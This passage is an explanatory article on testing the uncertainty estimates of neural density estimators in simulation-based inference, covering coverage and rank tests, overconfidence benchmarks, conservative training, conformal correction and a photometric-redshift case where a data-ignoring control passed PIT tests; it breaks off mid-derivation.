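# Checking the uncertainty estimates of neural density estimators, and what goes wrong when they are used unchecked

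## What a neural density estimator claims, and how the claim can be tested

A neural density estimator is a neural network that outputs a probability distribution. An ordinary regression network takes in a measurement and returns one estimate of the quantity to be inferred from it. A density estimator returns a probability density for every value that quantity might have, so users get both a best estimate and an indication of how far off it may be. Astronomers use these networks to estimate the masses of merging black holes from gravitational waves, cosmologists use them to infer the contents of the universe from maps of galaxies, and neuroscientists use them to fit models of nerve circuits.

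The distribution that a neural density estimator outputs can be wrong. It wastes information if it is too wide, but does more harm if it is too narrow, because it leads users to rule out plausible values and nothing in the output shows the error. A very small example is enough to explain most of the methods needed to check for this.

### A ball, an angle and a distance

*Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) introduces the subject with a program that simulates throwing a ball. The program takes the throwing angle θ and returns the measured distance x. The force of the throw is fixed, but a random tailwind and a random error in the measuring tape make the distance vary between throws at the same angle. The scientific problem is to infer the angle from a reported distance, such as 13 metres.

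Bayesian statistics answers with the posterior, the probability distribution of the unknown parameter once the data are in. Bayes' rule gives it as

p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x).

The prior p(θ) describes beliefs about the angle before the throw, here a bell curve cut off at 0 and 90 degrees. The likelihood p(x | θ) is the probability of a distance given an angle. The evidence p(x) is the overall probability of that distance, averaged over all angles. A low throw and a high throw can both land at 13 metres, while a throw in between goes further. The posterior for 13 metres therefore has two humps, which a best guess with an error bar would describe badly.

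For the ball, one could work out the likelihood by averaging over the wind. A realistic simulator may contain thousands of hidden random quantities, and then nobody can write the likelihood down. Simulation-based inference only requires running the simulator. One draws angles from the prior, simulates one throw for each, and keeps the pairs (θ, x). Deistler and colleagues made 1,000 such pairs. On a scatter plot of them, the posterior for 13 metres is the distribution of angles along the line x = 13. No simulated throw lands at exactly 13 metres, so the network has to estimate this distribution from the points around the line.

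The network can learn any of three quantities for this purpose. Neural posterior estimation trains it to output an approximation of the posterior directly, q(θ | x). Neural likelihood estimation trains it to output the distribution of distances for each angle, q(x | θ). The user then multiplies this by the prior and samples from the product with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard algorithm that moves among parameter values and visits each in proportion to its probability.

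Neural ratio estimation replaces the density with a classifier. The classifier receives an angle and a distance and has to tell whether they belong together or come from a shuffled deck. If training presents matched and shuffled pairs equally often, the best possible classifier outputs

d = p(θ, x) / [p(θ, x) + p(θ) p(x)], and therefore d / (1 − d) = p(x | θ) / p(x).

That ratio times the prior is the posterior, by Bayes' rule. For instance, a classifier output of 0.8 gives a ratio of 4, so this angle is four times as probable given the distance as it was under the prior.

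All three kinds of network are normally amortized, which means that after one round of simulation and training they can be applied to any new observation without retraining. The ball-throwing network works for 15 or 16 metres as well as for 13. This saves time, but Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, thinks it matters more that an amortized estimator can be tested on many simulated observations. How long such tests take varies a great deal. A posterior network produces its samples in milliseconds. A likelihood network needs a new Monte Carlo run for every test case, and Deistler and colleagues spent about seven hours on 200 test cases for a model of human decision-making. Sequential variants, which aim the simulations at one observation, need fewer simulations but make such tests impractical.

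The network also needs a way to express a two-humped distribution while keeping the total probability at one. The usual device is the normalizing flow, which Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, review at length. Draw u from a simple base distribution, usually a normal one, and pass it through an invertible function T to get θ = T(u). Where T stretches the space the probability thins out, and where T squeezes the space it piles up, so

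q(θ) = b(u) / |det J(u)|, with u = T⁻¹(θ),

where b is the base density and the determinant of the Jacobian matrix J measures the local stretching. With a single parameter the determinant is just the slope of T. The function θ = 40 + 5u, for example, turns a standard normal into a normal with mean 40 and standard deviation 5, and the density falls by a factor of 5. A flow chains many less trivial steps of this sort, with settings that depend on x. The chain remains invertible and the stretching factors multiply, which keeps the density exactly computable. "Flow" refers to the path of the samples through the steps, and "normalizing" to the return trip, which turns complicated samples back into normal ones.

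### The training loss and its unknown floor

Training a posterior network means adjusting it to minimise the average of minus the log density that it assigns to the true parameters of the N training simulations:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log q(θᵢ | xᵢ).

A network that gives low density to the angle behind a simulated throw pays for it. It may not be obvious that this produces honest widths as well as good guesses. The reason is that, with unlimited training data, the loss for any given x splits into two parts:

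−∫ p(θ | x) log q(θ | x) dθ = ∫ p(θ | x) log [p(θ | x) / q(θ | x)] dθ − ∫ p(θ | x) log p(θ | x) dθ.

The first integral on the right is the KL divergence from the true posterior p to the network's estimate q. It measures how far apart the two distributions are, is never negative, and is zero only when they are equal. The remaining term is the entropy of the true posterior, which does not depend on the network, so the loss is smallest when q equals p. Thiele (2026), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, proves this result both this way and with a Lagrange multiplier. Both proofs assume infinitely many simulations and an infinitely flexible network.

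Suppose the true posterior is Gaussian, and the network gets the centre right but predicts a width s times the true one. The KL divergence is then log s + 1/(2s²) − 1/2. This is 0.16 for s = 0.7, and 0.10 for a width too large by the same ratio, s = 1.43. The loss therefore penalises overconfidence, and somewhat more than it penalises underconfidence.

The user cannot see this penalty, because the training loss is the KL divergence plus the entropy, and the entropy is unknown whenever the posterior is. A final loss of 1.30 might be the lowest possible value, or it might be 0.16 above it, with every error bar 30% too short. Comparing the losses of two networks on fresh simulations shows which is better on average, but not whether the better one is accurate.

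### Credible regions and coverage

To test the stated uncertainty one has to turn it into something that can fail. A credible region at level 1 − α is a set Θ of parameter values that holds that share of the estimated posterior:

∫ q(θ | x) dθ, taken over Θ, = 1 − α.

Many sets satisfy this. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) uses the smallest, which contains all values whose density exceeds some threshold. For the 13-metre throw, that region can consist of two separate ranges of angles. The paper found that every algorithm it tested was overconfident on at least one problem.

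One test case settles nothing. As *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out, a correct 95% interval misses the truth 5% of the time, and Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only on average over the prior, so that even many repetitions at one fixed angle would be misleading. The simulator supplies what is needed: draw a parameter from the prior, simulate data from it, and see whether the region computed from the data contains the parameter. The expected coverage is the probability that it does,

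coverage(1 − α) = E[ 1(θ ∈ Θ(x, 1 − α)) ], with (θ, x) drawn from p(θ, x),

where 1(·) equals one if the statement in the brackets is true and zero otherwise. With n test cases the estimate is simply the fraction of hits. An estimator is calibrated if its expected coverage equals the stated level at every level. It is overconfident where coverage falls short, and conservative where coverage at least reaches the level.

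A calibrated estimator is not necessarily useful. An estimator that ignores the data and always returns the prior has perfect expected coverage, so it can pass coverage tests despite being useless. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, distinguish calibration from sharpness, which is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, and judge forecasts by their sharpness subject to calibration.

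### Ranks and PIT values

Coverage records only whether the truth fell inside a region. For a single parameter one can also ask where it fell. The probability integral transform, or PIT value, is the share of the estimated posterior that lies below the true value θ₀:

PIT = ∫ q(θ | x) dθ, taken from −∞ to θ₀.

A PIT value of 0.5 means the true value is at the estimated median, and 0.98 means it is far out in the upper tail. Over many test cases, a calibrated estimator gives PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

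Most estimators produce samples, and *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) presents a version of the test for them. It is usually called simulation-based calibration, though "rank test" is plainer.

1. Draw a true value θ₀ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator at θ₀ to get data x.
3. Draw L samples from the estimated posterior q(θ | x).
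4. Count the samples that are smaller than θ₀. This count, between 0 and L, is the rank.
5. Repeat for N simulated data sets and plot a histogram of the ranks.

The rank divided by L is an approximate PIT value. An earlier procedure treated such quantiles as continuous, and Talts and colleagues show that it reported an error in a linear regression that the software had fitted correctly. Using whole-number ranks avoids this problem.

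Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, set out the identity that makes the ranks uniform when the posterior is correct. The argument takes two lines:

p(θ₀) p(x | θ₀) = p(x) p(θ₀ | x), so for any given x the true value θ₀ is itself a draw from the true posterior.

If q = p, then θ₀ and the L samples are L + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so each of the L + 1 possible ranks of θ₀ has probability 1/(L + 1).

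Modrák and colleagues also warn against confusing this with the related fact that averaging correct posteriors over all simulated data sets gives back the prior. Checks based on that average are sensitive to different errors.

The shape of a non-uniform histogram suggests what is wrong with the estimated posteriors. If they are too narrow, the true value falls outside the bulk of the samples too often, so the extreme ranks fill up and the histogram is U-shaped. If they are too wide, the true value falls in the middle of the samples too often and the histogram has a hump. A slope indicates bias. For example, if the posteriors lie too low, the true value is above most of the samples and the bars rise to the right. With likelihood and ratio estimators, the similarity between successive Monte Carlo samples can also produce spikes at both ends unless the user thins the samples first.

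The rank test checks each parameter separately, so it misses a posterior that gets every parameter right individually but the correlations between them wrong. Ranking by something other than a parameter's value can help. Deistler and colleagues note that ranking the truth and the samples by their estimated density, log q(θ | x), turns the rank test into the expected coverage test. If 80% of the samples have higher density than the truth, the truth lies on the edge of the 80% region. The coverage curve plots the observed coverage against the stated level. It follows the diagonal for a calibrated estimator, runs above it for a conservative one and below it for an overconfident one.

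### An error bar 30% too short

In the earlier example, the Gaussian posterior's stated width is 0.7 of the true width. Its "95%" interval extends 1.96 stated standard deviations either side of the centre, which is 0.7 × 1.96 = 1.37 true standard deviations, so it covers only 83%. The "50%" interval extends 0.7 × 0.674 = 0.47 true standard deviations and covers 36%. The table compares these figures with those for a posterior of the correct width whose centre is always one standard deviation too low. It also gives the standard error, the typical chance error in the measured coverage of a calibrated estimator, which is the square root of c(1 − c)/n for level c and n test cases.

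| Stated level | Coverage, width 0.7 of the truth | Coverage, centre one standard deviation too low | Standard error, 100 cases | Standard error, 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 33% | 5.0 points | 0.7 points |
| 90% | 75% | 74% | 3.0 points | 0.4 points |
| 95% | 83% | 83% | 2.2 points | 0.3 points |
| 99% | 93% | 94% | 1.0 points | 0.1 points |

Coverage barely distinguishes the two faults. A curve below the diagonal means that the intervals miss the true value too often, which can happen because they are too narrow or because they are in the wrong place. The rank histogram shows which fault is present. With the narrow posterior, about 18% of the ranks fall in the lowest tenth and 18% in the highest, instead of the expected 10% in each. With the shifted posterior, 39% fall in the highest tenth and 1% in the lowest.

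A fault of this size is easy to detect. At the 95% level the shortfall is 12 points, which is more than five standard errors even with 100 cases. It would also show in a histogram of 200 cases and ten bars (Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 cases per bar). If the posterior were correct, nearly every bar would hold between roughly 10 and 31 cases, but the narrow posterior would put about 37 in each end bar. Smaller faults need many more cases. If a posterior is only 5% too narrow, its "95%" interval covers 93.7%. That shortfall of 1.3 points is too small to detect with 100 test cases but is four standard errors with 5,000. Deistler and colleagues say such tests typically need between 1,000 and 10,000 simulations to be reliable.

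The number of test cases varies between papers. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) tests a posterior estimator for a damped oscillator on 200 cases, finds the curves of all three parameters slightly below the diagonal, and interprets this as mild overconfidence. With 200 cases, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points at the 95% level and 3.5 at the 50% level, so a dip of a few points could be chance, although the fact that all three curves dip the same way is some evidence of overconfidence. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) uses 1,000 new simulated pairs per problem. Its curves follow the diagonal on most problems and fall clearly below it on one, where the model also has to generate 92 coordinates of pure noise.

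Passing the test also does not mean that the posterior is accurate. Delaunoy simulates a falling feather, with the strength of gravity and the feather's drag as the unknowns, and trains four estimators on the same 10,000 simulations. The rank test, applied to the product of the two unknowns over 1,000 test cases, rejects three of them at the 1% level. The posterior estimator has the lowest p-value, 0.000033, and only the ratio estimator passes, with 0.22. Yet the average log density at the true parameters is 1.55 for the posterior estimator and 0.90 for the ratio estimator. Subtracting these averages cancels the unknown entropy of the true posterior, so the posterior estimator is closer to the true posterior by 0.65 in average KL divergence, even though the test rejected it. A p-value measures how strong the evidence of some imperfection is, but it is a poor measure of how large the imperfection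 is, and here the test covered only one combination of the parameters.

Coverage is averaged over many data sets, so opposite errors can cancel. Suppose an estimator makes half of its posteriors too narrow by a factor of 0.7 and the other half too wide by a factor of 1.35. At the 50% level the errors cancel and coverage is 50%. At the 95% level coverage is only 91%, because the wide posteriors can exceed the target by at most 5 percentage points, which is less than the narrow ones fall short. Checking the whole coverage curve catches this mixture but can miss others, and a scientist with one data set wants to know whether the posterior for that data set is reliable. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a variant of the rank test that checks the inference for the observed data.

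### Where the error comes from

A network may be poorly trained because it had too few simulations or because the optimiser stopped at a poor solution. The remedy is more simulations or better training. Thiele regards limited simulation budgets as the critical problem for cosmology and astrophysics, where each simulation can take an enormous amount of computation.

Extra simulated throws do not help if the network is too rigid. If the ball-throwing network can output only a single Gaussian, the training loss drives it towards the Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the true posterior. For the 13-metre throw, this Gaussian peaks between the posterior's two humps, at angles that would have sent the ball further. A million extra throws would only place the peak there more precisely. The remedy here is a more flexible family of distributions, such as a flow.

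The simulator itself may also be wrong, which is called misspecification. If a gust stronger than any in the program carries a real ball beyond every simulated distance, no angle in the model explains the observation. Deistler and colleagues warn that the network's answers can then become erratic, and that it need not return a very wide posterior or the posterior for the longest throw in its training data. Coverage and rank tests cannot detect this, however many cases one runs, because the test throws come from the same faulty program as the training throws. Thiele adds that reducing one fault often worsens another, since a more faithful simulator is usually slower and the same computing budget then produces fewer training examples.

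A failed test does not show what caused the failure. Talts and colleagues drew the slopes of a regression from a prior with standard deviation 10 and fitted them under a prior with standard deviation 1. The histogram was U-shaped, as it would be for a badly trained network, even though the posteriors were computed correctly.

Three kinds of checks are in use, and they differ in what they compare. Coverage, rank and PIT tests compare the estimates with known truths, which are available only for simulated data. Ensemble checks compare separately trained networks with each other. Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni (2025) caution in *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles* that disagreement reveals a fault, but agreement may only mean that all the networks converged to the same wrong answer. Checks against an independent estimator compare two methods that estimate the same posterior in different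 ways. These can require so much computation that *Tracing the Cosmic Origins* (2026), a reconstruction of the density of matter in the early universe, relies on an expected coverage test instead.

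## A benchmark in which every method tested was overconfident somewhere

In 2021, developers of simulation-based inference methods judged them mainly by how closely an estimated posterior matched a known true one. Hermans and colleagues objected that such scores don't show whether the estimate is too narrow or too wide. In their example, a classifier trained to distinguish samples of the estimated posterior from samples of the true one scores 0.7 in both cases, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. But only the narrow estimate would lead a scientist to rule out plausible values. Hermans and colleagues therefore measured the expected coverage of seven methods on seven simulators, and found that every method was overconfident on at least one simulator.

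### Seven methods on seven simulators

The simplest simulator draws four points from a two-dimensional Gaussian whose centre and shape depend on the parameters. Others model a queue, predators and their prey, an epidemic spreading across a grid, and collisions between electrons and positrons. The two from astronomy simulate the gravitational waves from a pair of colliding black holes and the density of a stream of stars disturbed by clumps of dark matter. On a single processor core, a thousand runs take about 0.2 seconds for the fastest simulators and 11 hours for the star stream. None of the problems involves inferring more than three parameters at once. The credible regions were computed by evaluating the posterior on a grid, and the computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

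Two of the methods, neural posterior estimation and neural ratio estimation, are amortized. The other five start afresh for each observation. Three of these are sequential versions of posterior, likelihood and ratio estimation, run here in ten rounds. After each round, they use the current posterior estimate to choose the next parameters to simulate, which concentrates the simulations near the observation. The last two are forms of approximate Bayesian computation, an older technique that doesn't use a neural network. It simulates data for many parameter values and keeps the values whose data lie close to the observation.

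Simulation budgets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 runs. For every budget, Hermans and colleagues trained five networks per amortized method and tested them on at least 5,000 fresh simulations. They tested the other methods on only 300 simulations, because those methods require a complete new inference for each one.

| Method | Simulators on which they could measure coverage | Test cases per budget |
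|---|---|---|
| Posterior estimation, amortized | 7 | 5,000 to 100,000 |
| Ratio estimation, amortized | 7 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Posterior estimation, sequential | 5 | 300 |
| Ratio estimation, sequential | 5 | 300 |
| Likelihood estimation, sequential | 3 | 300 |
| Approximate Bayesian computation, simple | 5 | 300 |
| Approximate Bayesian computation, in rounds | 5 | 300 |

Overconfidence was greatest at small simulation budgets and among the methods that must be rerun for each observation, even though the sequential methods among them are meant to save simulations. The amortized methods tended to be more conservative, but both had coverage below the stated level on at least one problem. Larger budgets generally raised the density that an estimator gave to the true parameters (sequential ratio estimation on the queue was an exception), but they did not guarantee that coverage reached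 the stated level.

The overconfidence of approximate Bayesian computation is more surprising, because accepting rough matches might be expected to make the posterior too wide. With 1,024 simulations, the simple version kept the 100 closest, almost a tenth of all draws from the prior. Hermans and colleagues suggest that loose matching can shift a posterior as well as widen it, and that estimating a smooth density from a small number of samples adds further error.

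The coverage curves of five of the seven methods are rough, so comparisons between methods call for caution. Each of these curves is based on 300 test cases, which gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points at the 95% level and 2.9 at the 50% level. Those five methods also ran largely on the default settings of a public software package, and tuning might have helped them. Hermans and colleagues expect the same or worse results with more parameters, but did not test this.

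### Sequential methods and the cost of checking them

A sequential method can reinforce its own errors. Suppose it has to infer the angle of a throw that travelled 13 metres, which may have been low or high. If 1,024 simulated throws are divided evenly over ten rounds, the first round gets about 100. If the first posterior estimate misses the high angles, the second round simulates hardly any high throws, and the network lacks the training examples that would correct the mistake. Hermans and colleagues offer this feedback as a possible explanation for the overconfidence they measured, but they did not isolate it in an experiment.

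Checking a non-amortized method for such an error takes a lot of computation, because every test case needs new simulations and new training. On the simulators that the methods had in common, evaluating a non-amortized method took about 2,800 CPU days on average, compared with about 200 for an amortized method, even though it was tested on far fewer cases. For the star streams, the simulations for one inference at the largest budget would occupy a processor core for 60 days, so 300 inferences would take 49 years on one core.

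Even when completed, a test of this kind does not check the scientist's own result. The 300 inferences produce 300 separate networks, each for its own simulated observation, and none of them will analyse the real data. The test therefore measures how well the training procedure works on average. With an amortized estimator, the test checks the same network that will analyse the real data.

Delaunoy notes that newer truncated sequential methods have narrowed this gap. They cut the prior down to the region that still looks plausible for the observation and train a network that is valid throughout it. Researchers can then check coverage locally, without retraining, by drawing test parameters from the truncated prior. But if the truncation has cut off the correct value, the local check will miss the error, because no test parameters come from the discarded region.

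### What averaging five networks does to coverage

Hermans and colleagues also tested a cheap remedy for the amortized methods, which is to train five networks on the same simulations from different random starting points and average their posteriors:

q̄(θ | x) = (1/5) Σ qₖ(θ | x).

If network k has centre μₖ and standard deviation σₖ, and μ̄ is the mean of the five centres, the variance of the average is

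(1/5) Σ σₖ² + (1/5) Σ (μₖ − μ̄)².

The first term is the average of the five variances. The second is the spread of the five centres, which no single network's uncertainty estimate includes. A large spread can itself be a warning sign. The averaged posterior is therefore wider than a typical member whenever the networks disagree. Because −log is convex, the training loss of the averaged density is also never higher than the average of the five losses.

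If each network's posterior has 0.7 of the true width, and training errors also shift its centre at random, typically by half a true standard deviation, a single network's "95%" interval covers the true value about 78% of the time. Averaging the posteriors of five networks raises coverage to roughly 88%. In units of the true variance, the average variance within the networks is 0.49 and the variance between their centres is 0.20 on average, so the width rises from 0.7 to about 0.83. The random shifts also partly cancel, which brings the centre closer to the correct one. Even an unlimited number of networks would reach only 91%, because averaging cannot remove the narrowness they all share.

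In the benchmark, the ensembles had consistently higher coverage than the average single network, but some were still overconfident. On the four-point problem, where Hermans and colleagues varied the ensemble size, larger ensembles had higher coverage.

They also tried bagging, which trains each network on a bootstrap resample, a set of simulations drawn from the original set with replacement. Bagging did not always raise coverage above that of a single network, although resampling would be expected to make the networks disagree more and so widen their average further. Hermans and colleagues suspect that the networks had too little training data. A bootstrap resample contains only about 63% of the distinct simulations in the original set, which was already small.

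### The case for posteriors that are too wide

Hermans and colleagues conclude that an approximate posterior should be conservative at any simulation budget, even if it does not closely match the true posterior. Their argument rests on Karl Popper's view that science advances by refuting hypotheses. A credible region that is too small can lead researchers to reject a true hypothesis and can misdirect later work, whereas one that is too large only fails to rule out a false hypothesis. Delaunoy gives the mass of the dark matter particle as an example. Small masses correspond to warm dark matter and large ones to cold, so an overconfident posterior that favoured large masses could wrongly exclude the sterile neutrino, a much-studied candidate for warm dark matter.

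This is a good argument for a scientist whose only aim is to exclude values, but excess width causes other problems. A posterior that is 1.43 times too wide has twice the correct variance, which is roughly equivalent to throwing away half of the data. Excess width can also hide a real conflict. Suppose two experiments disagree by 3.5 true standard deviations, which is strong evidence that one of them, or the theory behind both, is wrong. If both reported widths are 1.43 times too large, the disagreement shrinks to 2.4 standard deviations and may be mistaken for chance. In a risk calculation, excess width can cause a false alarm. If a dangerous threshold lies three true standard deviations above the centre, the probability of exceeding it is 0.13%, but the wide posterior puts it at 1.8%.

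Delaunoy accepts part of this objection, agreeing that extremely underconfident posteriors are uninformative and that the right trade-off between reliability and information depends on the use. Delaunoy also points out a difficulty with the definition, which is that regions of highest density depend on how the parameter is expressed. If θ has a standard normal posterior, its 95% region runs from −1.95 to 1.95, which corresponds to values of exp(θ) between 0.14 and 7.02. But the 95% region computed directly for exp(θ) runs from 0.03 to 5.23. An estimator can therefore be conservative for the logarithm of a mass and overconfident for the mass itself. Delaunoy advises choosing the scale on which experts would regard a flat distribution as uncertain.

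An accurate posterior is still better than a wide one. The argument for erring toward wide posteriors is strongest when there are too few simulations to train an accurate network, and most proposed fixes address that situation.

### Training methods that favour caution

Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation*, modify the classifier that separates matched from shuffled pairs in ratio estimation. With d̂ as its output, they call it balanced if

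E[d̂] over matched pairs + E[d̂] over shuffled pairs = 1.

A classifier that averages 0.8 on matched pairs, for instance, must average 0.2 on shuffled ones. The best possible classifier d always meets this condition, so imposing it leaves the ideal solution unchanged. To see this, note that the two expectations sum to the integral of [p(θ, x) + p(θ) p(x)] d. The bracket is the denominator of d, so it cancels and leaves the integral of p(θ, x), which equals 1. Training adds a penalty of λ times the squared deviation of the sum from 1.

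They prove that every balanced classifier satisfies E[d / d̂] ≥ 1 over matched pairs, with a corresponding inequality for shuffled pairs. They interpret this to mean that a balanced classifier tends to be less confident than the ideal one, which draws the posterior towards the prior. The inequality alone does not establish this. If the correct output for a matched pair is 0.5 and the classifier returns 0.01, the ratio is 50, so a few badly overconfident outputs could be enough to satisfy the inequality. Delaunoy's thesis concedes that the theorems provide intuition but do not guarantee coverage.

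The experiments are more persuasive. On six of the seven simulators (all but the star streams), the balanced estimator was conservative at every budget from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations, averaged over five training runs. The ordinary estimator was often overconfident, especially at small budgets. With few simulations, the balanced estimator gave lower density to the true parameters than the ordinary one did, but this difference disappeared as the budget grew. The results also depend on the strength of the penalty, λ. For the particle collisions with 1,024 simulations, coverage reached the stated level at a λ of about 25. When λ was about 1,000 or more, the classifier began to return 0.5 for every pair, which is perfectly balanced but makes the posterior equal to the prior. A coverage test would not detect this, because the prior has perfect coverage. The recommended default for λ is 100.

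*Balancing Simulation-based Inference for Conservative Posteriors* (Delaunoy, Miller and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to algorithms that estimate the posterior directly, which most applied scientists use. An estimated posterior density q and the prior density p define a classifier, d̂ = q / (q + p), so the same penalty can be applied. The balanced versions were conservative on most of the five test problems. The exception was Two Moons, whose posterior consists of two crescents, where every algorithm stayed overconfident. Normalizing flows also had trouble meeting the balance condition when trained on few simulations, because they have to learn the prior as well as the effect of the data. Starting the flow close to the prior reduced this problem. The penalty needs an explicit density, so it does not work for diffusion models that only produce samples.

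With only tens of simulations, a penalty is hard to enforce, so Delaunoy uses Bayesian neural networks instead. These replace the single set of network weights with a probability distribution over weights and average the posteriors of many networks drawn from it (100 in these experiments). An ensemble is a crude version of the same idea. Delaunoy designs the prior over networks so that, before any training, the averaged posterior is close to the simulator's own prior and therefore close to calibrated. With a standard prior over networks, the average is miscalibrated from the start, and a handful of simulations cannot be expected to correct this.

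On four test problems, the resulting posteriors were conservative or only slightly overconfident, even with only about ten simulations. But they could need orders of magnitude more simulations than an ordinary network to become equally informative. Reducing the weight of the prior over networks to 1% recovered much of the information but caused some overconfidence when simulations were few.

Delaunoy also tried the method on simulations of the distribution of matter in the universe, each of which takes roughly 800 CPU hours. The task was to infer the density of matter and the strength of its clumping from 24 numbers that summarise how galaxies cluster. A single network was overconfident when trained on few simulations, while the Bayesian version, with the prior's weight at 1%, was conservative and needed only a few hundred simulations to be informative. Because each simulation takes so much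 computation, only 200 were available for testing, which makes the measured coverage imprecise.

Posterior estimation still often gives overconfident results when there are few training simulations. Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, treat this as overfitting. Their method minimises the worst loss over a set of distributions near the training data, instead of the average loss on the training simulations. Nearness is measured by Wasserstein distance, which is how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. A network that puts a narrow spike of density on each training parameter does badly under this loss, because a small shift in the parameter takes it off the spike. On standard test problems, the method consistently improved coverage and calibration, and reduced the gap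 between the loss on the training simulations and the expected loss on new ones.

### Correcting the regions after training

Users can also correct the credible regions without changing the network. Hermans and colleagues suggest reading the correction off the coverage curve. If the stated standard deviation is 0.7 of the true one, a region has to extend 1.96 / 0.7 = 2.8 stated standard deviations on either side of the centre to cover 95%. This is the network's "99.5%" region, which the user then reports as the 95% region.

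This restores coverage without correcting the posterior. If the network's centre is one standard deviation too low, the interval has to grow by about 35% to reach 95% coverage, and it is still centred too low. Any further calculation that uses samples from the posterior still uses the uncorrected distribution.

With a finite number of test simulations, the measured coverage curve is uncertain. Conformal prediction, a general statistical technique, takes this into account. The user holds back B simulations from training and gives each a score that is high when the network assigns low density to the true parameter, such as −q(θ | x). The region for a new observation contains every parameter whose score is no higher than the k-th smallest of the B scores, where k is (B + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 2,000 simulations held back and a target of 90%, k is 1,801. If the new parameter and observation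 come from the same source as the 2,000 held-back pairs, the new pair's score is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the joint ranking. It is therefore among the lowest 1,801, and the region contains the true parameter, with a probability of at least 90%, regardless of how good the network is.

But the guarantee holds only on average over observations. Suppose a network's posteriors are exactly right, and half of them have a standard deviation of 1 and the other half of 3. The wide posteriors have a lower peak, so a common density threshold cuts off more of them. Setting the threshold for 90% coverage overall gives 96% coverage for the narrow posteriors and 84% for the wide ones. The network's own 90% regions would have had 90% coverage in both cases, so the calibration made coverage worse for both groups.

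*CP4SBI* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to adapt the threshold to the observation. The first uses a regression tree to sort the simulated observations into groups with similar scores, then sets a separate threshold for each group. The second replaces each score with its rank among the scores of samples from the network's posterior for the same observation. When the score is based on density, this rank is the credibility level at which the region first includes the parameter, so the method amounts to resetting the credibility level, as Hermans and colleagues suggested, with the conformal guarantee added. In the example above, this second method would leave both halves at 90%.

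They tested both variants on ten problems with known posteriors, so that they could measure coverage for individual observations. They used 8,000 simulations for training and 2,000 for calibration. On eight of the ten problems, both variants came closer to 90% coverage for individual observations than the existing methods did. On the predator-prey simulator, the common threshold was better. With only 2,000 simulations in total, the tree had no advantage over the common threshold, probably because too few calibration simulations fell into each group. The rank-based variant did better. The measurements are more reliable for some problems than for others, because some had 500 observations with known posteriors and others had 10.

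Both variants approach correct coverage for every observation only as the number of simulations goes to infinity. Cabezas and colleagues explain that, without strong assumptions about the data, a method that aims for exact coverage at every observation either produces uselessly large regions or has too little coverage for some observations. A scientist with one real data set can therefore get a guarantee about the procedure, but not about the region it produced for that data set.

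Coverage tests are used more widely than the methods designed to make posteriors more conservative. Delaunoy cites six applied papers from 2023 and 2024 that include a coverage test. Three of them reported overconfidence but did not change their algorithm. As of the end of 2024, Delaunoy knew of no practical use of any of the conservative methods, and attributed this to how recent they were.

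## Galaxy distances: a useless estimator that passed the quantile tests

An estimator that always returns the prior has perfect expected coverage. Astronomers ran into this weakness of coverage tests when they compared programs that estimate galaxy distances.

The expansion of the universe stretches the light of distant galaxies on its way to us. The redshift z is the fractional stretch, so at z = 1 every wavelength has doubled. More distant galaxies have higher redshifts, so astronomers use redshift to measure distance. The most reliable way to find a galaxy's redshift is to take a spectrum and see how far its known features have shifted, but this takes too long for a large survey. The Rubin Observatory's Legacy Survey of Space and Time is expected to record billions of objects, and Merz, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DEEPDISC-PHOTOZ*, consider it impossible to take spectra of even a tenth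 of them. For most galaxies, astronomers have to estimate the redshift from the brightness in six colour filters, and this estimate is called a photometric redshift.

Six brightness values often fit more than one redshift. Galaxy spectra drop steeply at certain wavelengths, and it can be hard to tell which drop the filters have detected. A drop at 122 nanometres in a galaxy at redshift 2.6 and one at 365 nanometres in a galaxy at redshift 0.2 both appear at about 438 nanometres. The posterior then has two humps, like the one for the ball thrown 13 metres. Surveys need the whole distribution for each galaxy. Merz and colleagues' network, for example, outputs the weights, centres and widths of five Gaussians.

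### Eleven codes and a control

Schmidt, Malz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of probabilistic photometric redshift estimation approaches*, tested eleven such programs for the Rubin survey's dark energy collaboration. Three of them (ANNz2, METAPhoR and SkyNet) use neural networks. Others use decision trees, Gaussian processes or comparison with template spectra. The programs that learn from examples received the brightness and true redshift of 44,404 simulated galaxies, and the template programs received a complete set of templates. Every program then returned a redshift distribution for each of 399,356 other galaxies, given only that galaxy's brightness.

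The training galaxies were deliberately drawn at random from the same population as the test galaxies, an ideal condition that real surveys cannot achieve. Any faults therefore had to come from the programs themselves.

Schmidt and colleagues added a control called trainZ. It ignores the brightness values and gives every galaxy the redshift distribution of the training set, so it is useless for finding the distance of a particular galaxy.

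They then computed the PIT value of every test galaxy and measured in three ways how far these values were from uniform. trainZ beat all eleven real programs on all three measures. They also counted extreme PIT values, those below 0.0001 or above 0.9999, which should make up 0.0002 of the total. trainZ had exactly that share, while four of the real programs had more than 100 times as many.

### Why ignoring the data gives uniform PIT values

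Let p(z) be the redshift distribution of the whole population and F(z) its cumulative distribution. An estimator that returns p(z) for every galaxy gives a galaxy with true redshift z₀ the PIT value F(z₀). Over the whole test set, the true redshifts are draws from p(z). For any u between 0 and 1, therefore,

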